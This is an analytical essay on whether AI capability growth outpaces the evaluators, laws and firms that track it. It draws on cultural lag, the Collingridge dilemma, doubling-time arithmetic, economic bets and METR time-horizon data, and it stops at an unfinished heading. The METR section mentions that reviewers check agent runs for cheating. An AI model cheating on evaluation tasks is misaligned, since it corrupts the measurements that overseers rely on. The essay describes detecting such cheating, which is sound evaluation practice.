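# Does AI progress outpace the researchers and institutions that track it?

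## What the claim says and where it comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve within months, and many people doubt that the researchers, companies and governments that follow them can keep up. The same worry arose over earlier computer technology. When a United States appeals court ruled in 2001 on whether Microsoft had competed unlawfully, some of the conduct at issue was six years old, and the judges remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". Gary Marchant (2011) pointed out in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that, because of the delay, the court had to decide what to do about software that was already obsolete.

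The claim is that AI capability advances faster than evaluation, research, law and adoption, which each move at their own speed. If so, tests, studies and laws address systems that newer ones have replaced, and organisations are still learning to use those older systems. A journal article can be accurate about the model it tested and still mislead a reader who assumes that model is current.

### Terms

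The *capability* of an AI system is what it can do when someone uses it well, even if no one uses it that way yet. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so a model can lose the label without changing.

An *evaluation* is any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the working time a skilled human would need. At that rate, a model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though it may finish them in minutes.

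*Adoption* means people and organisations starting to use a technology and making the changes in working practice that it requires. It can lag well behind capability, as when a model can already prepare a company's tax return but no accountant trusts it to.

A *tracker* is any person or institution that has to keep up with AI models, such as a testing group, a university laboratory, a regulator, a court, or a firm deciding what to buy.

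### Three meanings of "outpaced"

People who say that AI outpaces its trackers may mean that the trackers are late by a constant amount of time. For example, a testing group might always publish its results 18 months after a model's release. That delay is inconvenient but manageable, because readers who know about it can allow for it.

People who make this claim may mean that the delay is growing. If a regulator once needed two years to write a rule and now needs five, anyone who plans by its old record will allow too little time.

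Or they may mean that the tracker never learns what it needs to know. The information may not exist yet, the people who have it may not share it, or the tracker may be using the wrong categories. Tekla Emborg gives an example of wrong categories in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act covered systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI, so it did not anticipate the rise of large language models such as ChatGPT. Working faster with the same categories would not have prevented the omission.

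For the first two meanings some simple arithmetic helps. Suppose that a quantity doubles every T months and that a tracker is L months late. The delay leaves room for L/T doublings, so in the meantime the quantity has grown by a factor of

2^(L/T).

Researchers have reported doubling times of seven months and four months for the time horizons of frontier models. If L is 18 months, time horizons grow by a factor of about 6 at the slower rate (about 2.6 doublings) and about 23 at the faster rate (4.5 doublings). So if a study describes a model with a one-hour time horizon, the frontier at publication is about six hours in the slower case and nearly a full day in the faster one.

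The tracker in this example takes 18 months in both cases, so it falls further behind only because the models are improving faster. If the doubling time drops from seven months to four, the tracker would have to cut its delay from 18 months to about 10 to keep the factor at 6.

The formula also shows why "the gap is widening" is ambiguous. If the delay stays at 18 months and the doubling time at seven, the frontier is about five hours ahead when the latest study describes a one-hour model. Three doublings later, after 21 months, the latest study describes an eight-hour model and the frontier is about 40 hours ahead. The gap in hours has grown eightfold, but the ratio and the delay haven't changed. A graph of an exponential curve pulling away from a slower one shows the growing gap in hours, and it would look much the same whether or not the institutions had slowed down.

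Trackers that update at intervals fall further behind than their publication delay suggests. If an annual survey comes out 18 months after the models it covers, it is 30 months out of date by the time the next one appears. With a seven-month doubling time, the gap grows from a factor of about 6 to about 20 over that year. Many laws have no scheduled update, so their lag L keeps rising.

This assumes that growth stays exponential throughout the delay and that T is known. Because T is in the exponent, a modest error in it produces a large error in the factor, as the jump from 6 to 23 shows. L is measured from the date when the tested model was at the frontier, so if the researchers chose a model that was already old, L includes its age at that point.

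A model that can do six-hour tasks is not six times as useful or six times as dangerous as one that can do one-hour tasks. Growth in task length matters when it crosses a threshold that a decision depends on, and each decision has a different threshold. For example, a procedure for reporting accidents may need no change after task length has doubled ten times, but two doublings may be enough to make a list of things that models cannot do worthless.

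### Ogburn, Collingridge and Marchant

The American sociologist William Ogburn set out the general idea in 1922 and named it cultural lag. He distinguished material culture (factories, machines, raw materials) from adaptive culture, the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to material culture. Because the two depend on each other, a change in the machines requires a change in the rules, which usually comes later. Ogburn called the time in between a period of maladjustment.

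Ogburn's main test measured how long American law took to adapt to industrial accidents. Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue his employer and prove negligence, which suited farms and workshops with simple tools and few accidents. Machine industry then made injuries common, and employers acquired strong legal defences against such suits. Ogburn had no accident statistics for the early period, so he applied accident rates from the 1910s to the 1870 workforce and estimated about 3,500 deaths that year among some 3.5 million men in industry, transport and trade. He concluded that the country came to need automatic compensation for injured workers sometime between 1850 and 1870. Most industrial states had it by about 1915, a delay of 45 to 65 years.

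Ogburn gave ordinary reasons for such delays. Sometimes nobody has invented the new rule, but that does not explain the American delay, since Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884. Most state legislatures met only every second year. One group needed the reform but society as a whole had to enact it, and the costs often fell on people who gained nothing. People also attach moral approval to arrangements that once worked. None of these obstacles is permanent, and in Ogburn's example they were overcome quickly in the end. By January 1922, all but six of the 48 states had a compensation law in force.

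Ogburn acknowledged that a lag is hard to measure, because one needs dates for both the change in conditions and the response, and evidence that the old rule fits the new conditions worse than it fitted the old ones. The 20-year range in his own starting date shows how imprecise such figures are. He also warned that not every proposed reform is an improvement, so the failure to adopt one does not prove a lag. Both cautions apply to AI, where people often treat the absence of a law as a delay without first establishing which law was due and when.

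David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996) reconstructs the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know what those effects are while they can still change the technology. Early on, they can change it but do not know enough to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the car, whose design and use were easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could foresee air pollution or leaded petrol. Decades later the harms were obvious and the car was very hard to change.

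Collingridge explains the late stage by entrenchment: other technologies come to depend on the one in question, so changing it means changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that entrenchment is also political, because groups with an interest in the technology's survival gather around it and obstruct control.

Collingridge's argument also applies to slow technologies. The car, for example, took decades to become entrenched. At least in the early stage, the people and institutions tracking a technology cannot yet know what they need to know about it, so a faster legislature would not help. Collingridge recommended favoring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at small cost.

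Croy finds a weakness in that remedy. Easily corrected systems cost more, so somebody has to decide how much correctability to buy. That requires estimating how likely and how serious the mistakes will be, which is the foresight Collingridge said nobody could have. In 1908 nobody could have priced a programme for monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy answers that knowledge comes by degrees. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908, and most technologies lie somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. This seems right, and it weakens the dilemma considerably, because if partial forecasts are possible, better and earlier information has some value even when incomplete. Genus and Stirling observe that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with Collingridge's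 reasoning, which may be why the bleak version is more familiar.

The *pacing problem* is the claim that technology changes faster than the law and institutions meant to govern it. The term is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). Marchant's chapter in that volume describes two mechanisms behind the problem.

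One problem is that legislators write rules as if conditions will not change. In 1990 the US Congress set penalties for states with too much ozone in their air, on a scale tied to the existing standard of 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. When the agency changed it in 1997, the penalties no longer made sense, and years of litigation followed. Similarly, the Delaney Clause of 1958 banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon found that perhaps half of all chemicals do so at very high doses, but Congress did not update the clause until 1996.

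The other mechanism is that the institutions themselves are slowing down. Legislatures act on a subject when a crisis forces them to, and may then leave it alone for decades. Courts follow precedent by design, and US agencies must produce ever more analysis before a new rule can survive a court challenge, which legal scholars call ossification.

Of the three authors, only Marchant argues that the delay is growing, and his evidence is uneven. Much of his case for accelerating technology rests on steady doubling times, such as the number of scientific journals doubling about every 15 years over two and a half centuries. By the formula above, a steady doubling time and a steady delay leave the ratio between technology and law unchanged. The ratio grows only if the doubling time shortens or the delay lengthens. Marchant has some figures that show a shortening doubling time. The computing power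 that $1,000 buys had doubled every two years, and then doubled every year over the most recent three decades. For a lengthening delay, he relies mainly on ossification, though he acknowledges that scholars dispute its extent and causes. He calls his examples of late law "anecdotal". He also quotes the US Office of Technology Assessment complaining in 1986 that technological change was outpacing the legal structure. Since the complaint was already current then, it is good evidence that law lags behind technology but much weaker evidence that the lag is growing.

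Other statements of the idea are stronger than the measurements behind them. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) credits the best formulation to the writer Larry Downes, who said in 2009 that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, records officials and researchers saying that government moves more slowly than AI, that safety research moves more slowly than capability research, and that technical standards develop more slowly than government or safety research needs. Only the last point came with a number, the four to five years it took to write one international standard on AI risk management. The other two were participants' impressions. *The Moral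 Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) contrasts exponential capability with linear oversight in a figure that illustrates the idea but does not measure it.

### The charge of technological determinism

Critics have long objected that this whole picture puts technology in the driver's seat. LibreTexts' *Ogburn's Theory* distinguishes hard determinism, the view that technology governs social structures, from soft determinism, which holds that technology drives progress but that people may still decide some of the social outcomes. Talk of law "lagging" suggests at least the soft kind: the machine arrives from somewhere, and society adjusts. Yet law and money also shape which machines arrive. The Internet grew out of computer networks that the US military paid for. Ogburn's own example runs partly the other way too. Once compensation laws made accidents expensive, factory owners had a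 reason to make work safer, and in a group of iron and steel plants the frequency of accidents fell by about half in the years after 1912. (Ogburn did not credit the laws alone.)

Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* applies the objection to AI. It argues that if people describe AI as fundamentally out of control, the most they can hope for is to put up "guardrails", and they stop asking what to build in the first place. In *Cultural Lag*, Briggle and Mitcham make a related point about the phrase "catching up". The phrase suggests a technical task with a known endpoint, but deciding how to respond to a technology means deciding what kind of society people want.

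The reply is that a claim about delay requires only that, over some period, the models change more than the tests or laws that refer to them, which is a much weaker assumption than determinism. Even if investors, governments and rival companies chose that speed, the court in the Microsoft case would still have had obsolete software in front of it. A technology's technical properties also still matter once we know who paid for it and why. One of those properties is how quickly the models improve, and trackers have to deal with it whatever its cause.

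But the reply does not support every claim that advocates of the pacing problem have made. Marchant considers two responses, slowing the technology or speeding up the law, and sets the first aside because history makes it "highly unlikely" for technologies with economic or military value. Allenby, his co-editor, goes further, arguing that cultures which block a technology will, other things being equal, eventually be dominated by those that embrace it. These are claims about competition, and measuring a delay does not establish them. Emborg argues that slowing development may be both possible and wise, and says that industry lobbyists have encouraged the belief that it is not. She points to the open letter of March 2023, in which thousands of signatories asked for a moratorium on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest. The letter shows that many people wanted a slower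 pace, but not that anyone could have enforced one. In terms of the formula, the determinist reading assumes that people can change only L, but if the critics are right, people can also change T.

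## The argument that fast progress changes nothing

Some people accept that AI improves very quickly and conclude that nobody needs to hurry. If new models leave work and daily life much as they were, it hardly matters that studies and laws describe the old ones. Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. AI has improved fast for years.
2. Work, the economy and daily life have changed little in that time.
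3. So further fast progress will also change little.

Another version of the argument is that people have always said AI was moving fast, so the latest advance is not news. Both versions differ from the complaint that AI moves too fast for rules to matter, because people who make that complaint assume AI has large effects.

### Who makes the argument

Writers assert the two premises more readily than the conclusion. The commentator Richard Hanania comes close to asserting all three in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world, and says that people who made the first have "clearly been correct". Then he asks, "Where is the growth? The job loss?" But he calls the lack of disruption puzzling, which doesn't mean he expects it to last.

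Middle Layer's *Things Aren’t Changing That Fast* (2026) also contains both premises. It suggests asking a dentist, a plumber or a high school teacher how AI has changed their job, and expects them to say that it mostly hasn't. But it ends by predicting that the gap between the technology and everyday life will close. The Daily Illini, a student newspaper, does state the conclusion, saying that AI is improving but everyday life "isn't going to completely change because of it". Its reasons are that people need time to adapt and that hobbies and friendships require a human touch. None of the three sets out the whole argument, so the numbered version is a reconstruction of an attitude.

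The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology", but they do not hold the view that fast progress changes nothing. Prospect reports that they expect AI to transform most fields over decades.

The variant is easier to find. In *The Cycle of AI*, Skycak describes a pattern that repeats every couple of decades: AI makes progress, people think human-level AI is close, it fails to arrive, and then "nothing is AI, until more progress is made. Rinse & repeat." The Conversation's *Is artificial intelligence a job killer* uses what it calls AI's "checkered past" to play down newer warnings. In the 1960s Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years.

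Simon was wrong, and his record is a good reason to doubt forecasts like his. But a report that a model has completed a task is a test result, and Simon's mistake has no bearing on whether it is correct. Skycak's own examples also weaken the variant. Around 1960, people counted a program as AI if it searched through a maze of actions to reach a goal. By 1970, they called that "just reasoning as search". The programs worked, but people had changed the label. If enthusiasts announce an imminent transformation every decade whatever the state of the technology, their latest announcement is no evidence either way, and one has to look at what the models can do.

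### Levels, thresholds and steps

What a company can do with a model depends on how capable the model is, not on how quickly it improved. A technology can improve very fast for years and still be too weak for a given job. This is an objection to the main argument, which rests on the assumption that speed itself produces effects.

If fast AI progress has not yet changed a job, it may still do so soon. Suppose a job consists of tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and the employer has no use for a model that can only do shorter ones. A model's time horizon starts at 15 minutes and doubles every four months. After 16 months it has doubled four times, to four hours. Capability has grown sixteenfold, but the job has not changed. Four months later the horizon reaches eight hours, the model can complete about half of the tasks, and the job begins to change.

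An employer may need the model to succeed more than half the time. If the model's horizon at the required success rate is only a quarter of its 50% horizon, the 50% horizon has to reach 32 hours, which takes another eight months. A stricter requirement postpones the change, but the observer still sees nothing happen for a long time beforehand.

Something like this seems to have happened in programming. Middle Layer cites Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who in about a month went from writing 80% of his code by hand to doing 80% of it with AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). Coding models had already been improving for years.

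Jobs require different levels of ability from AI, so its economic effects appear gradually if those levels are far apart and together if many jobs require roughly the same level. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gives a reason to expect some effects to appear together. The best people in office work produce a disproportionate share of the value, so models below their level add less than a comparison with the average worker suggests. He writes that once models match the best people, the impact "might be quite explosive".

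Patel also gives a reason to doubt that task length is the right threshold. A biologist told him that her work had recently involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that one could easily train a model to do that. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and people handle a hundred such small tasks a day, so a separate training process for each would not be worthwhile. Human workers learn these tasks on the job. If models cannot, they might still be unable to do a job long after their time horizon passes eight hours.

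Self-driving cars had a similar problem. According to Prospect, they took far longer to develop than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road, such as a box falling off a lorry ahead. So although the eight-hour example shows that we can't infer the future from the past, nobody can use it to predict when a particular job will change.

The argument also assumes that future steps will be the same size as past ones. At a constant doubling time, each step is larger than the last. The business professor Ethan Mollick writes in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (One Useful Thing, 2026) that AI could do a four-minute task in 2024 and 17 hours of human work in April 2026. After that, METR, the research group that measured this, could no longer do so accurately. Four minutes doubled eight times is about 17 hours. The first four doublings add one hour and the last four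 add 16. A ninth would add another 17 hours, as much as the first eight combined.

In *Nobody's Thinking Enough About AI*, the investor and software developer John Loeber says most people can imagine only linear growth. FAI's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* calls the repeated underestimation of AI progress "exponential blindness". But usefulness does not grow in proportion to task length, so larger steps have larger effects only where a task's absolute length matters, as it does for the employer with the eight-hour tasks.

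### Has so little changed?

The premise that little has changed also needs care, because effects take time to appear. In *Why Isn't Everything Different Yet?*, the software developer Dave Griffith recalls that when electricity became available, most factories replaced the steam engine with one electric motor in the same spot, driving the same central shaft. This was rational because the building, the workers' skills and the insurance were all based on the shaft. About thirty years passed before factories were redesigned around a separate motor for each machine. Griffith lists the steps that remain for AI, including making the models reliable enough to trust, redesigning the work and settling who is liable for mistakes.

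The calculation for delays in tracking also applies to delays in effects. If effects appear two years after a model's release and time horizons double every four months, today's effects come from models with time horizons 1/64 as long as those of current models. Those effects are weak evidence of what current models will do.

Patel calls the appeal to slow adoption "cope", a way to gloss over the models' lack of the abilities that most jobs need. He borrows the researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that skilled and enterprising immigrants join a new economy immediately, so an AI with the same abilities would too. He had earlier said in Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that large firms haven't rebuilt their work around AI because humanlike labour is hard to get out of the models, not because managers are "stodgy".

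The comparison with immigrants works for a system that can do a whole job. If a model can do only parts of a job, the employer has to rearrange the rest, which is the slow process Griffith describes. Both explanations could be true at once. To separate them, one would have to stop improving the models. The effects would then keep growing for years as firms reorganised if Griffith is right, but would soon level off if Patel is. Neither explanation implies that further progress will change little, and Patel expects AI that can take over almost all knowledge work within "the next decade or two".

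The statistics that show no change are late and coarse. Middle Layer guesses that AI has transformed the work of 10–20% of software engineers, who are perhaps 1% of the workforce. That is 0.1–0.2% of all workers. If they had each produced as much as the average worker and then doubled their output, national output would rise by 0.1–0.2%, which no economist could distinguish from ordinary yearly variation. Frazier and Turan (2026), in *Forecasting AI's Impact on the Economy with Deger Turan, CEO of Metaculus*, ask whether the existing tools for understanding the economy can keep pace.

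Slow statistics can miss an effect that is recent or confined to one occupation, but not a transformation of the whole economy that has been under way for several years. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal found no clear productivity jump across the economy, according to 凤凰网科技's *ChatGPT发布1200天，AI距离真正变革还有多远？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article. It is safe to conclude that any effect on total output was still modest.

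People also reset what they count as normal. Loeber points out that most users still meet AI through the same chat window, so they don't notice how much the model behind it has improved, and they quickly go from amazement to taking it for granted. Some changes are large for the people concerned but invisible to everyone else. In early 2026, an undergraduate commenting on a blog post about AI agents said they knew students who had used AI to write all their essays since 2023. That is one anecdote, but a student starting university today might not think of this as a change at all.

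Patel defends one form of resetting. He says that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 model in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. It could not, so he concluded that such work requires more than he had realised. Revising an estimate like this is ordinary learning. Forgetting a change that did happen is different, because it distorts people's answers when they are asked whether AI has changed anything. Neither affects an unemployment rate, so the distortion is worst when the evidence comes from asking people how different their lives feel.

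### How much the absence of change should count

The lack of visible change is still evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how to weigh it. Under that rule, the probability of a hypothesis after an observation is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by how likely the observation would be if the hypothesis were true.

Take two hypotheses, that AI's effects will never be large and that they will be large but late, and start with even odds. If effects will never be large, the chance of seeing no visible change by now is high, say 0.95. If they will be large but late, it is also fairly high, say 0.80. Then belief in "never large" becomes

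(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 54%.

The observation has moved belief by four percentage points, because both hypotheses predicted it. If we replace the late hypothesis with one that predicts large effects at once, the chance of seeing nothing yet under the new one is only 0.20, and the same calculation gives 0.475 / 0.575, or about 83%.

Most people should give some weight to all three possibilities. With equal starting beliefs, the result is as follows.

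| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance of no visible change yet | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects never large | 33% | 0.95 | 49% |
| Effects large but late | 33% | 0.80 | 41% |
| Effects large at once | 33% | 0.20 | 10% |

Belief that effects will be large at some point falls from 67% to 51%, which gives the sceptic some support. But the entire fall comes from people who expected large effects immediately, and belief in late effects rises.

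These probabilities are illustrations, and readers may reject them. The 0.80 matters most. Griffith's list of slow steps supports a high value. Someone who thinks capable AI would spread immediately, but that the models are not yet capable enough, could also choose a high value. A low value would suit someone who believes both that current models can already do most office jobs and that firms adopt such tools quickly.

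The 0.80 also has to be lower for later dates. Suppose someone who believes in late effects sees a 40% chance of no visible change by the end of 2030 and a 10% chance of none by the end of 2035. If nothing has changed, the probability of "never large" rises from 50% to about 70% in 2030 and about 90% in 2035. Someone who answers 0.80 for every date never has to go above 54%, so evidence no longer guides their belief in late effects.

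### What failed predictions count against

Sceptics can point to many failed predictions. Computer scientist Cal Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* collects several from a single year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that in 2025 the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, expected ChatGPT to do real-world tasks such as filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Marc Benioff of Salesforce announced a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Newport reports that none of this happened. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent once spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

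These failures should lower trust in the people who made the predictions and in their method, which was to assume that success at programming would soon carry over to other work. Hanania distinguishes predicting how fast the models will improve from predicting what the economy will do with them, and being right about the first doesn't show skill at the second. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, was right that the technology was promising but wrong when he said that people should stop training radiologists.

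Newport's evidence concerns 2025, though, and some of it is now out of date. He accepted that agents were already good at programming, and by early 2026 Karpathy was using them to write most of his code. By that autumn, Mollick could give an agent a couple of sentences of suggestions and get back the research, charts and layouts for an article, which he says would have taken him hours. This is one professor's experience with work that suits AI well, but it is the sort of task outside programming that Newport said agents could not yet manage.

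Newport ends with "Enough of the predictions" and recommends responding to what AI can do now. This is good advice about how much attention to give a chief executive's forecast, but it is flawed as a rule for planning, because laws and training courses take time to prepare. Planning only for present capabilities assumes that the models will stay as they are, and so far that assumption has been less accurate than Altman's predictions.

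### Delay claims that can fail

Sceptics also object that "wait longer" can never be refuted. The historical comparisons make this worse because their timescales vary. Griffith says that factories took about thirty years to make full use of electricity and that the internet took about a decade to transform commerce. *Fact checking AI claims*, Weeks's reply to an essay that compared AI to the arrival of Covid, gives 50 years for electricity and more than 20 for the internet. The figures depend on the start and end dates chosen, so someone who says only that AI will be "like electricity" can defend that claim for half a century.

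Griffith's essay provides the basis for a better claim. He estimates that AI is transforming the economy at 5–10 times the historic speed. Electricity took thirty years to have large effects, so at that rate AI would take three to six. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, those effects should arrive between late 2025 and late 2028. Griffith does not draw this conclusion himself, but if electricity is the right comparison, an economy that still looks ordinary in 2029 would be strong evidence against his estimate.

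Bets force people to be specific. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan says that AI, like electricity or the internet, will take decades to have its full effect. He then calls his own description of the disagreement "vague poetry" and gives the literal terms of a $5,000 bet that runs to the end of 2044.

A bet's odds also show how confident the bettor is. In Grilo (2025), *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate*, Vasco Grilo bets $2,000 against $1,000 that US unemployment in 2027 will be below 8%. The bet is worth taking only if he thinks he has more than a two-thirds chance of winning. But one reader who would take Grilo's side argued that even if AI replaced a great many jobs, it would also cause an economic upswing in which people found new ones. If so, unemployment would be a poor test of whether AI's effects are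 large.

The writer Freddie deBoer produced the most detailed set of terms. As Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes him, he offered the blogger Scott Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would remain basically "normal" through February 2029. zeshen, in *zeshen's shortform*, lists many of the conditions, all of which must hold for deBoer to win:

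- unemployment is no higher than 18%;
- at least 68% of people aged 25–54 are in the labour force;
- no official occupational category has lost half its jobs;
- inflation-adjusted GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its level of February 2026;
- labour productivity has grown by no more than 8% in any one year and 20% over the three years.

This is a good example of a falsifiable claim, but the limits are very wide. American productivity could grow by 6% a year for three years, roughly three times its usual rate, and deBoer would still win. A win would rule out an economic upheaval by 2029 but give little evidence of whether AI had large effects short of that. He could also lose for the wrong reason. Both zeshen and the economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, point out that some occupational categories are so small that one might lose half its jobs without any wider transformation.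 DeBoer replied to Kling that he had found it hard to choose thresholds that a disaster unrelated to AI would not break.

Traders on the Manifold prediction market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* at one point gave deBoer a 61% chance of meeting every condition. The other 39% therefore covers the chance that he misses a condition because of a pandemic or a tiny occupation, as well as because of AI.

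Kling gives deBoer about a 60% chance of being right over three years but still rejects his scepticism, because he thinks "many or all" of the benchmarks will fall over six or eight years. A normal economy in 2029 would therefore be only weak evidence against Kling's view, but a normal economy in 2034 would show that he was wrong. Patel also gives a date, predicting that by 2030 AI companies will earn hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue without having automated all knowledge work. He expects to discover more missing abilities by then, a prediction that is much harder to get wrong.

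A claim of this kind needs an effect, a size, a date and a probability, and it helps to say what should happen if AI has no large effect. For example, someone might give a 70% probability that the number of US bookkeepers will fall by at least 15% within three years of models reliably completing full-day bookkeeping tasks. A sceptic might put the probability at 10%, since employment could fall that much for other reasons.

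If a reader starts with even odds between the two views and the fall does not happen, the probability of the sceptic's view rises to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30), or 75%. If the fall does happen, that probability drops to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.70), or about 13%. The three years begin when the models can do the task. If they never can, the forecast of capability has failed and the claim about delay remains untested.

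## How fast AI capability is rising

The seven-month and four-month doubling times in the earlier examples are for time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit research group. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure because it was unclear what a benchmark score meant for real work. A score of 90% on one exam is hard to compare with 40% on a harder one, whereas time horizons use the same unit, hours of human work, for every model.

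### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them finishing tasks as fast as they can. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its results, defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. METR uses experts' estimates for tasks without reliable timings. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

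Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the chance of success at each task length. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and k measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The chance is 80% when (t/h)^k = 1/4, which gives

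t = h / 4^(1/k).

If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The ratio between them is about ten, so k was about 0.6.

A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed on about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its odds vary from task to task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who knew the code well might need much less time.

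### From minutes to hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The first five rows below come from that revision, and the last two are later measurements.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
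| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond METR's reliable range |

For 2019 to 2025, the January revision gives a doubling time of 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. For models since 2023 it is 131 days, a little over four months, and for models since 2024 it is 89 days.

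These figures differ partly because growth sped up, so a trend line that starts later is steeper. A shorter period also contains fewer models, so each one affects the estimate more, and METR gives no confidence interval for the 89-day figure.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's old task set, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes. On the new set, the same models had horizons of 3.5 and 214 minutes. OpenAI released the two models about 29 months apart, so the old figures imply a doubling every 188 days and the new ones imply one every 148 days.

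A doubling time of four months has the best support among the competing figures. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 135 days for the first part of 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. The time horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 in nine months, an average of 3.7 months per doubling.

The 89-day figure may partly reflect an easy stretch of tasks. Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that, among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's estimate for GPT-4o, from May 2024, was about five minutes, so the trend since 2024 includes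 most of that easy stretch. But the rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 was still fast, and all of it was above 30 minutes.

The horizons are less certain than the doubling times. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR relies on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of people. ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several other ways of handling the human timings in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. A plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time is unaffected. An error that grew with task length would change the doubling time. For instance, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and recent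 progress look slower. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

Estimates for the newest models are very uncertain. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of more than 14 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Its lower end equals the central estimate for Opus 4.5, released less than three months earlier. METR's Joel Becker told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the result to 8 or 20 hours. Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 is clearly better than earlier models, but it is hard to tell how much better.

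Forecasters who followed the trend have nevertheless tended to guess too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, when Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours, she thought that forecast was much too low. Cotra, who works at METR, treats the 12-hour figure as only a rough estimate.

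### Tasks without a clear answer

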